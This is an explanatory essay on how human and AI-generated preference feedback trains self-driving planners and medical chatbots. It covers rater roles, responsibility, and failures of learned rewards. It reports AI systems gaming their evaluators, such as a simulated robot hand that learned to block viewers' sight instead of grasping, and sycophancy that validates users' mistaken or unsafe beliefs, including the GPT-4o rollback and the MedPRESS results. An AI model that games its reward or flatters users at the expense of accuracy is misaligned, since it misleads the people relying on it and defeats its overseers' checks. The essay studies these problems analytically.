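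Later papers describe these labels differently. Yang and colleagues say that DriveCritic learned from pairwise human preferences. *DriveJudge* (2026), which reuses some of the pairs, attributes the labels to GPT-4 with human verification. Neither description matches Song and colleagues' account, so an investigator would need to check the original paper to find out who judged what.

### Takeovers without a driver

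A takeover by a human driver seems to offer a better kind of evidence, because the driver faces a real situation and has a stake in the result. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the source of the takeover method that Yang and colleagues describe, used no human drivers in its experiments. Instead, a rule-based program called PDM-Lite took over in a simulator, where it had perfect information about the road and surrounding traffic.

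The program PDM-Lite took control from the driving model for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed from the model's by more than a fixed threshold. The model first learned to copy these corrections, then trained on preference pairs built from them. A person inspected the records and discarded the small share in which PDM-Lite crashed, left the route or got stuck.

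Liu, Gao and colleagues report a Driving Score 12.5% higher than the previous best method on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark that rewards completing a route and penalises violations. This shows that corrections can improve a driving model when they come from a capable and consistent source. Human takeovers would be harder to interpret, since a driver may intervene out of nervousness or to take a different exit. Liu, Gao and colleagues say that academics have hardly studied real takeovers because no takeover data are public.

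### Pairs from a safety formula

DriveDPO builds its pairs with the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), the simpler predecessor of EPDMS. A simulator plays each trajectory forward and calculates

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays on the drivable area. If either is zero, the whole score is zero. The other terms measure progress along the route ($EP$), time to a possible collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$). All the terms range from 0 to 1.

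For each scene, the model proposes 1,024 trajectories. The preferred trajectory has the best combination of PDMS and similarity to the recorded human path. The rejected trajectory is the one closest to the human path among those with a PDMS below 0.3. The model learns from these pairs to distinguish a safe imitation of a human driver from a similar-looking unsafe one.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving recordings, DriveDPO scored 90.0 out of 100, compared with 88.8 without the DPO stage and 88.1 for the best imitation method tested. Human drivers scored 94.8. But NAVSIM uses PDMS, the same score that selected the training pairs, so the gain mainly shows that the model learned to score well on PDMS. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that PDMS can't capture every risk. On Bench2Drive, DriveDPO completed 30.6% of routes successfully, barely more than the 30.0% of the best alternative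 tested.

The recorded human driving still helped in ways the formula did not. When Shang and colleagues removed similarity to human driving from the training before DPO, the model drove more aggressively and its collision-avoidance score fell from 97.9 to 95.3 out of 100.

TrajHF scored even higher on NAVSIM, at 93.95, but Li and colleagues credit their network's design for that result, not human feedback.

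Other papers use the word "preference" more loosely, for training signals that software calculates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, train on "preference annotations" produced this way. The software takes the quarter of trajectories closest to the expert's, combines rule scores with similarity to human driving, and labels trajectories "desirable" or "undesirable" using two thresholds that the researchers set. Oh (2025), in *LaViPlan*, describes learning pairwise preferences, although the reward measures distance from a recorded path. Oh considers the cost of human feedback a particular problem for path planning.

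### Gemini as the rater

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can account for circumstances that a fixed formula leaves out. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choose one of 12 trajectories produced by a driving model. Gemini received camera images and top-down drawings of the trajectories, and answered questions about the scene and its hazards before choosing. The researchers then paired its choice with each of the 11 others.

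They tested several kinds of training on Waymo's dataset, using the human raters' scores as the measure:

| Training | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7.29 |
| With Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 |
| With imitation of the top-rated human paths | 7.84 |
| With that imitation and pairs from human ratings | 8.01 |
| With that imitation and Gemini's pairs | 8.16 |

The best version was 11.94% better than the pretrained model but only 4.07% better than imitating the human paths that people had rated highest, so imitation alone accounted for almost two thirds of the total gain.

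Training on Gemini's pairs produced a higher score than training on the human pairs. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that Gemini's pairs gave the model more varied examples of what to avoid. Gemini also supplied more pairs, 11 for each scene compared with at most three from the human ratings, so the result doesn't show that Gemini judges any one pair better. The version trained on human pairs stayed closer to the top-rated path, with an average error of 2.67 metres instead of 2.88. Gemini's own choices scored 7.30, hardly better than the 7.23 for the pretrained model's most likely trajectories.

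### Two trajectories past a school bus

Suppose a car on a four-lane road in the United States comes up behind a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing. Drivers generally have to stop in this situation. In trajectory A, the car moves smoothly into the empty left lane and passes the bus. In trajectory B, the car rolls forward a little and waits.

A rater told to pick the more comfortable ride would probably choose A, because it involves no hard braking or delay. The children on the pavement may be barely visible, and if the labelling software shows only a top-down map, the bus may look like any other stopped vehicle. The rater could therefore follow the instructions carefully and still prefer an illegal manoeuvre.

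A also scores higher on PDMS. This assumes that nobody steps into the road in the recording, and that the reference planner used to measure progress would pass the bus and cover 20 metres in four seconds. Trajectory B covers 4 metres, so its progress score is 0.2.

| | A: passes | B: waits |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 1 | 1 |
| Stays on drivable area | 1 | 1 |
| Progress | 1 | 0.2 |
| Time to collision | 1 | 1 |
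| Comfort | 1 | 1 |
| PDMS | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The formula has no term for school buses. EPDMS adds terms for traffic lights and driving direction, among others, but neither would penalise A here. If a child had run out during the recording, A might have scored zero for a collision. The label would then depend on whether a child ran out, although A was just as reckless either way.

DriveDPO's full method gives a different result. If the recorded driver waited, B could be the preferred trajectory because it is similar to what the driver did. But A could never be the rejected trajectory, because its PDMS is far above 0.3. The DPO stage would therefore never train the model on a pair in which waiting is preferred to passing.

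A takeover record depends on what the car was doing and who was behind the wheel. If the car began to pass the bus and the driver braked, the record would rank waiting above passing, but if the car waited and an impatient driver steered around the bus, the ranking would be reversed. If the car passed and the driver did nothing, there would be no record. PDM-Lite would intervene only if it predicted a collision or its steering differed enough from the car's, so a disagreement about braking alone would produce no preference pair.

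### Who set the standard

In this example, someone other than the rater who preferred A may have made the decision that mattered. The rater's employer may have asked the rater to favor comfort, or the designers of PDMS may have rewarded progress without including a rule for school buses. In TakeAD, the comparable decisions are PDM-Lite's rules and the threshold for intervening. In VL-DPO, Gemini makes the choice, but the researchers selected Gemini and wrote the questions that lead up to its choice.

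Many of these systems also learn from recordings of drivers who never rated anything. The recording of a driver who waited behind the bus is evidence for waiting, but that driver never compared the alternatives or agreed to set an example for other cars. Blaming the driver for what a model learned would make little sense.

An investigator can inspect PDMS, like the dermatologists' reward table, and ask the developers why they relied on a formula with no term for school buses. If Gemini supplied the labels, the investigator could examine the prompt and the written reasoning, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove why the model picked one trajectory. If human raters supplied them, the instructions and the display matter as much as the labels. In each case, the developers decided that the source of the labels was good enough, and an investigator can ask them to justify that decision even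 if no human preferred the dangerous trajectory.

### What companies have disclosed

Several of these papers have authors at companies that make or operate cars, but they report research, not the training of vehicles on the road. Waymo had experts score trajectories for its dataset. VL-DPO has six authors, five of them at Waymo, and its method starts from a model trained on a large internal dataset. According to the paper, the method needs Gemini only to prepare the training data, not while the car is driving. Neither paper claims that Waymo's robotaxis learned from these ratings or from Gemini's choices.

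Li and colleagues say that their five annotators regularly label driving styles. But they tested TrajHF on recorded scenes, and they don't claim that Li Auto has put it into customers' cars. Four members of the TakeAD team work at Chang'an, another Chinese carmaker. The team writes that developers systematically record takeovers in real-world deployment, but it trained its own method on simulated ones.

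None of these papers comes from Tesla or Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, so they do not show whether either company trains its deployed systems on human preferences.

A company that says its cars learn from takeovers could mean different things. Li and colleagues used takeovers to find scenes worth labelling, whereas Liu, Gao and colleagues treated each simulated correction as the better action. So when a driver brakes for a school bus, the company might use the takeover to flag a difficult scene for labelling, or to train the next version of the system to stop.

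## Who supplies the feedback, and in what role

Companies that train AI systems often hire raters through other firms. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, Anthropic says that several "data work platforms" engage and manage the people who compare outputs for its Claude models. Outsiders may therefore learn that people rated a system's outputs, but not who those people were, what they knew or what the company asked them to judge, all of which affect a rater's share of the blame for an error.

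### Contract workers, doctors, drivers and users

The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google. Workers hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages because the agencies kept a share. Hundreds of workers lost their jobs in early 2025. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a summary of a Guardian investigation, reports that GlobalLogic paid $16 to $21 an hour. One rater said she was under pressure to work faster while handling material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

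Some recruits have little idea what they are applying for. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the Guardian's report, which begins with a recruiter approaching a technical writer in Texas about a job with a vague title.

Google told The Guardian that ratings from GlobalLogic workers help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. If so, the workers test Google's products rather than train them, and a mistaken rating could harm a patient only by making a product look better than it is.

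Experts earn much more. Mercor, a company that supplies specialists to AI developers, selects applicants through an AI-conducted interview. Fortune (2026) found that Mercor's job postings offered from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor claims an average of $86. The best available figures for physicians are weak because they come from 23 people who reported their own pay to Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, some of whom were writing prompts instead of judging answers. Their median pay was $170 an hour.

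The work pays well but offers little job security. Mercor's *Healthcare Expert*, a posting for physicians outside the United States, says projects may end early "depending on needs and performance". It also rules out access to confidential information from any employer or institution, so the doctors presumably judge answers without seeing hospital records.

*Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reports that doctors, lawyers and PhD holders grade model answers for several such firms. Others write answers. A participant told The Information that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult questions, which took about two hours each. At that rate, an answer costs roughly $200, far more than an ordinary preference label, and it gives the model an example to copy rather than a comparison.

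Less is public about the raters in driving. Waymo calls the people who scored its trajectories expert labellers, and Li Auto's researchers used professional annotators, but neither term means that the raters drive for a living. A company could collect takeovers from its own test drivers, whom it can train to intervene for consistent reasons, or from customers, who intervene whenever they like.

Ordinary users also supply comparisons. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presume that these choices help train a later reward model. An essay from the Social Science Research Council treats users' contributions to AI training as unpaid labour. A patient who asks about a drug dose could become a rater this way. She has more at stake than any contractor, but may be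 the least able to tell which answer is correct.

### Instructions and checks

Lambert notes that outsiders can't check whether a model behaves as its raters' instructions intended. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, but OpenAI doesn't publish how the document shapes data collection. Researchers also don't know how much professional raters follow instructions and how much they follow their own values.

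People who give feedback may not check whether the answers they prefer are accurate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic told crowdworkers to reward only honest and helpful answers but didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Discovering a wrong dose takes longer than the few seconds needed to test a link, and it requires some training, so preferences gathered this way would be poor evidence about doses.

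Companies can check whether raters are paying attention by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say the present system otherwise relies on an honour code or laborious expert review. They represent a rater's commitment by a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\theta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\right)$$

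If A scores 0.8 more than B, a fully committed rater ($\theta = 1$) picks A 69% of the time. A rater with $\theta = 0.5$ picks A 60% of the time, and one with $\theta = 0$ chooses at random. The company can't observe $\theta$, and a 60% split could also come from careful raters who see little difference between the answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore propose a bonus for raters whose answers to the hidden questions pass a statistical test. Those questions should have highly certain answers and look like the other questions. In experiments on the recruitment site Prolific, the hidden questions revealed raters' behaviour better than a standard survey attention check.

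Testing raters with questions that have obvious answers detects carelessness much better than ignorance. A rater could answer them all correctly and still miss a rare contraindication, because hardly anyone would include one in such a test.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Even attentive raters need to know what role the company wants their judgments to play. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, raters apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. In *evidence*, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, either a fact or what a community believes. In *authority*, raters have some right to settle the question because they represent the people the system affects.

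OpenAI's InstructGPT team described its project as extension, saying it was aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". It screened raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 project nearer to evidence because the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't screen them for agreement.

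| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' answers | Majority vote |
| Evidence of a fact | People with the relevant expertise | Measure agreement between raters | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Don't expect agreement, because the community may be divided | Keep the proportions |
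| Authority | A random or representative group | Don't expect agreement | Whatever is fair, which needs a separate argument |

Coyne argues that under extension, responsibility stays entirely with the developer. A rater who ignores clear instructions may have to answer to an employer, but the developer chose the policy and could have overruled the label.

When raters give evidence, the developer has a reason to defer to them, so they take on some of the responsibility for errors. A pharmacist who approves a dose without checking it has made a mistake of her own. The developer still has to explain why it chose her and what it did to catch such mistakes.

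When raters act as an authority, they decide a question instead of reporting an answer, so a label can't be wrong in quite the same way, though it can still be unreasonable. The developer would have to show that it chose the group fairly and followed the group's decision. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has any authority, and says the developer must also consent, at least implicitly, to the group's authority.

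Companies might find it convenient to say that the people giving feedback have one role while using them in another. Suppose a company advertises that independent doctors decided what counts as a safe answer, but drops doctors who disagree with its staff. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". The doctors seem to share responsibility for the result even though the company kept control of it.

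### A drug dose and a passing distance

In the earlier blood thinner example, the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. Whether the full dose is too high is a matter of fact, and Coyne himself cites medication dosage as a question for evidence. The company should therefore choose raters who know the drug and show them the kidney results.

Taking a majority vote helps only if the raters are competent. If three raters each have an 80% chance of judging a dose correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. And if all three learned from the same outdated guideline, their errors aren't independent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they're right.

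A single label on the dosing answer can also involve other kinds of questions. Whether the model should always ask for a kidney test before naming a dose is partly a matter of product policy, which raters could apply by extension. How much extra bleeding risk is acceptable to prevent a stroke depends on what patients value, so patients have a claim to authority over that question. Coyne recommends separating such questions and choosing raters for each. A doctor could then be responsible for the pharmacology but not for the company's preferred tone or patients' tolerance of risk.

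The question of how closely a car may pass a cyclist has similar parts. Suppose raters compare passing a cyclist at one metre with waiting behind for 15 seconds until there is more room. The chance of a collision at the car's speed and that distance is a fact, so crash data or traffic engineers' judgment would be better evidence than a passenger's impression. Whether cyclists feel threatened at one metre is a fact about a community's views, so cyclists are the obvious people to ask. Where the law sets a minimum distance, no rater has authority to reduce it.

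Above that minimum, people must still decide how much delay drivers should accept to give cyclists more room. A carmaker that treats this decision as extension sets the distance itself, has raters apply it, and answers for the consequences. Treating it as authority would require a group that includes both cyclists and drivers. A professional driver's experience helps answer the first question, about collisions, but doesn't give the driver any special right to decide how much danger other people should tolerate.

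### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Coyne's evidence role works best when competent experts tend to reach the same answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. The language models GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

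Three certified psychiatrists each rated all 360 responses without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 1,080 annotations. Each annotation contained eight scores from 1 to 5: severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, actionability, and boundaries (how clearly the response explained the limits of an AI system). Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other examples.

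The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between the responses, rather than differences between raters or random error. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging their scores raised reliability only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

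The average spread between raters was widest for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues nonetheless report the worst disagreement on suicide and self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points. More worrying, agreement was poor in every category and no better where a mistake could be fatal.

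Interviews afterwards suggested that the psychiatrists understood the task but had different ideas of a good response:

| Psychiatrist | Main concern | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the response could hurt someone | 4.19 |
| B | Whether the person would go on to seek help | 3.76 |
| C | Whether the response suited the user's cultural and social context | 3.64 |

They disagreed most about boundaries, though neither's standard seems careless. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C explained that a system can't determine how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult, so it should state its limits.

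Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would produce genuine agreement, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible approach to care. That is plausible for some of the disagreement. But a company could settle the dispute over AI reminders by adopting a rule. The psychiatrists would then decide whether each response falls under the rule instead of weighing the evidence for reminders. They would probably agree much more often, and the company would be responsible for the rule.

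The study has important limits. It involved three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, who judged single replies to synthetic prompts. Each rated a response only once, so nobody knows how consistent each psychiatrist was. They also scored responses instead of choosing between pairs, and people who use a scale differently might still agree on which of two answers is better. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as best on every scale, but elsewhere say that higher scores on the harm scales mean more harm. It's therefore unclear whether C, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the most danger or the least.

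### An average that nobody holds

In 163 of the 170 cases where psychiatrist A scored a response 4 for boundaries, C scored it 2. A developer who saw only the average of 3 would think these responses were middling, whereas A thought them good and C thought them inadequate.

Averages can also change which response wins. Suppose two clinicians score three possible replies to someone who hints at suicide:

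| Reply | First clinician | Second clinician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct the person to a crisis line at once | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ask questions and keep the person talking | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Express sympathy and add a phone number at the end | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The third reply has the highest average score, though neither clinician thinks it is the best. Preference labels don't solve this problem, because the clinicians disagree about every pair. A reward model that fits their labels would give all three replies the same score, but neither clinician thinks they are equally good.

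In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues propose training several reward models instead of one. If two-thirds of raters prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with two-thirds of the total weight should score A higher. Developers then train a separate version of the system on each reward model. They can show users several answers, let them choose a version, or pick a version at random in proportion to its weight.

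This suits questions about tone or values, but the random option would be reckless for questions of fact. If a third of raters wrongly approve an overdose, a system that reproduces their proportions could recommend it to a third of patients. Halpern and colleagues also point out that many mixtures of raters can produce the same proportions. A company that keeps only the proportions therefore can't later tell whether the doctors who objected to a dose were the kidney specialists.

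Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and having a person review any case on which the experts strongly disagree. For the hint at suicide, disagreement between clinicians would then make the system more cautious instead of being hidden in a score.

### Whether raters share responsibility for harm

The argument that they do has four premises:

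1. Raters' judgments change how the system behaves, so they can be among the causes of a harm.
2. Raters choose to do the work.
3. They know, or should know, that bad judgments could lead to injury.
4. People who freely contribute to a foreseeable risk share responsibility when the harm occurs.

The first premise establishes only causal responsibility, which requires no intention, as *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes. The second is true only in a weak sense for a contractor who risks losing the work by slowing down. Most of the dispute concerns the third and fourth premises.

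Many raters don't know how companies will use their labels. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* says that workers often aren't told who they are labelling data for, and AI Now Institute's *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below* reports that platforms rarely explain the purpose. A crowdworker who compares two paragraphs about blood thinners might reasonably think of them as writing samples. A doctor hired to judge medical answers has less excuse for thinking this. Some generalists are aware of the stakes, though. The GlobalLogic rater who worked on bladder cancer said she pictured a patient sitting in a car, searching for the material she was editing.

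Raters also can't foresee what effect one label will have, because training combines it with thousands of others and engineers decide how strongly the system follows the result. But in some projects, a few people supply most of the data. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) reports that 20 people gave 80% of the feedback in Anthropic's 2022 project, an average of 4% each. At that scale, one rater's habit of ignoring missing warnings could affect the system, although the rater probably wouldn't know how large their share was.

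Finally, raters don't decide whether to release the product, so they aren't to blame for inadequate testing or for selling the system to hospitals that can't supervise it. They are still responsible for careless work that they knew others would rely on. An engineer who certifies a faulty beam is at fault even if somebody else decides to open the bridge. But the engineer has the information to judge the beam and is usually in a position to refuse. A rater who has 90 seconds, no patient record and no way to answer "neither is safe" has much less information and much less ability to refuse.

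Given these objections, raters are responsible mainly for honest and careful work, judged by what they knew and the conditions they worked in. A doctor who approves a dose she hasn't checked may share some blame with the developer, but a crowdworker who followed instructions to reward clarity shares very little. The people who wrote the instructions, set the pace and chose crowdworkers for a medical question had more control and information than the crowdworker did.

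In *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, Buddeberg draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to defend a broader kind of responsibility. Young argued that people who take part in processes that produce injustice share a duty to help change those processes, even if they aren't to blame. On this view, a rater who notices that the form has no place to report a missing warning might have a duty to point this out. That duty would be fairer if companies gave raters someone to tell and didn't end their contracts for slowing down.

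### Patients, cyclists and others outside the pool

Most of the experts who give feedback in medicine are clinicians, including the physicians behind HealthBench and the three psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers, peer support workers and community health workers may judge a response by different standards. A strict reply that sends everyone to a professional might protect someone in crisis but be useless to someone who can't afford one, an effect the psychiatrists can predict but don't experience themselves.

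Patients' absence matters for different reasons depending on the role they would fill. A patient without medical training can add little about whether a dose is toxic, but patients have evidence that clinicians lack about whether a side effect is bearable. Leaving patients out of the choice of which risk to accept denies them a say in a decision about their own bodies, even if the clinicians guess their wishes correctly. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) similarly argue that involving a wider range of people in RLHF is fairer and improves what developers know.

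Asking existing raters to think harder about other people is of limited help. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes asking crowdworkers to explain how their identity and experience shaped their labels. Several became more aware of what they couldn't know, particularly about discrimination they had never faced. Some were uneasy about sharing personal details. A rater who admits to knowing nothing about dialysis is more useful than one who guesses, but the developer still needs to find someone who knows about dialysis.

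In self-driving, the customers who take over or rate a journey are inside the car. A cyclist beside it gives no feedback unless researchers seek out cyclists and ask them. A driver who notices the danger may protect the cyclist by taking over, but takeovers don't record a close pass that frightens the cyclist without bothering the driver. Unlike the car's owner, the cyclist also never agreed to use the system.

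A representative sample might not fix this. Suppose a carmaker asks 100 people whether a one-metre gap is enough when passing a cyclist, and 10 of them cycle regularly. Nine of the cyclists say no, but 54 of the other 90 people say yes. The one-metre gap wins 55 to 45, although nearly all the cyclists object to it. Coyne notes that a minority may need more influence than its numbers give it, and describes a method called jury learning, in which developers choose each group's share of the decision. If cyclists had half the weight, the one-metre gap would lose, with only 35% support.

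## How a learned reward can go wrong without anyone choosing the error

Preference training can produce a dangerous system even if every rater works carefully. Developers use a reward model's score as a proxy for what they want, such as correct medical advice. But the score predicts raters' approval, so correctness raises it only to the extent that it affected what raters approved.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues divided the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into those with the feedback, the reward model and the trained system. They called a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if solving it would require a method other than RLHF. Later work has reduced several of these problems, but seldom the ones they called fundamental.

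### Raters reward what they can see

Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of towards the object, because the viewers couldn't tell the difference. Casper and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors.

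A rater can see at a glance whether a medical answer sounds confident and warm, but checking a dose takes work. Similarly, a rater watching a replay of a drive will notice harsh braking but may not see the pedestrian it protected if a van is in the way.

Suppose raters compare a plain, correct answer about a drug with a friendly, confident one that contains an error. If they notice the error 30% of the time and otherwise choose the friendlier answer, the wrong answer wins 70% of comparisons. With a small $\beta$, as shown earlier, the trained system could give the wrong answer almost every time, even though 30% of the labels were right.

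Comparisons also don't record how much better one option is than another. Casper and colleagues imagine an option A that a rater always values at 1, and an option B worth 10. The rater recognises B's value in 40% of cases and otherwise thinks it is worth nothing. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth more even by the rater's own estimates, which average 4.

### Rare hazards in preference data

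If a hazard occurs in 1 of 10,000 driving scenes, 50,000 randomly chosen comparisons will contain about five examples of it. Some of these won't produce a useful label, because both trajectories may handle the hazard equally badly or the rater may not notice it. If half the pairs differ in how they handle the hazard, and raters notice it 60% of the time, the dataset will contain 1.5 useful labels on average, with a 22% chance of containing none.

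Even five good labels have little influence. If the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of only 5% in each pair, the penalty is about 3 per pair, or 15 in total. If an ordinary pair has a penalty of about 0.6, the whole dataset totals about 30,000, so the five hazard pairs account for one part in 2,000 of what training tries to reduce. Getting all five wrong lowers the reward model's measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

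A fleet that passes through a million such scenes a day would meet the hazard about 100 times. Rare drug contraindications pose the same problem because few raters will ever compare answers about a patient who has one.

Developers can look for rare cases, as Waymo did when it searched its driving logs. If 1,000 of the 50,000 comparisons included the hazard, the hazard would have 200 times as much influence on training. But someone has to think of the hazard first, and raters still have to recognise the safer response.

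### Training beyond what the raters judged

Training moves the model toward outputs with higher scores, including outputs unlike any the raters compared. Some of those scores are high only because the reward model is wrong. Researchers call it over-optimization when the score keeps rising while the quality people wanted stops improving or gets worse.

Suppose a medical model gives one kind of dangerous answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 2 points above the rest. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives it 0.7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 5%, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it is 96%. The raters may never have seen such an answer, because it was so rare during rating.

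Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without a penalty for moving away from the reference model often learn to produce nonsense. Developers can easily spot nonsense, but a fluent answer that leaves out a warning is much harder to catch.

Collecting fresh labels during training helps because raters can correct the new outputs, but it helps less if the system has stopped producing good alternatives. For example, if every answer omits a needed warning, raters can't choose one that includes it.

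Developers often evaluate a reward model by training a system on it and asking people whether they like the results. Casper and colleagues point out that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the test tends to miss the same errors that people missed during training.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users at the expense of accuracy. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found it in five commercial assistants and concluded that it probably reflects how developers train such models. The article describes a patient who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic model may go along with the fear and offer soothing words, whereas treatment would aim to show the patient that the fear is unfounded.

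The best-documented case in a product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which reached all users on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

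OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

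Changing the weights of the reward signals can favor flattery even if nobody intends it. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.5 points higher overall. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

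OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because some of them relied on the same kind of approval. In a trial with a small number of users, they seemed to like the new model, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

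This explanation is plausible but unproven. It comes from one company's early assessment of its own mistake, which included no test of whether removing the thumbs signal would eliminate the sycophancy.

### Users' preference for agreement

Experiments support one part of OpenAI's explanation, that users tend to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared the replies of 11 models with human judgments on 11,587 queries about personal matters. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

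The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a model that endorsed their actions or one that didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and some called them "objective" or "fair".

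Training on those ratings would probably have favoured the more harmful model. Cheng and colleagues infer that such training has already made products more sycophantic, but they didn't test this by training a model on the ratings. They also studied personal conflicts rather than medical advice, and compared agreement with disapproval, without a neutral option.

### Warm models without preference labels

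Raters may not be the only source of the problem. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used no preference labels. They took 3,667 chatbot replies, told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their meaning, and trained five models to copy the rewritten replies.

The warm models' error rate on factual questions was higher by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. Three models trained on cold, direct rewrites of the same replies did about as well as the original models or better, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors.

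Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely fell, except for the smallest model's score on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests could reasonably conclude that only the tone had changed. The result also makes it harder to blame a sycophantic answer on preference labels, because a company can cause similar errors just by showing a model friendly examples.

### Medical advice under pressure

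Sycophancy is more dangerous when a patient wants permission to do something unsafe. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a patient states an unsafe belief and then presses the model to agree over four more messages. A physician checked the expected safe position for every case. The researchers tested 20 models, most of them small or openly available, with four sets of instructions:

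| Patient's message | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| Asks the initial question | 5.9% |
| Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
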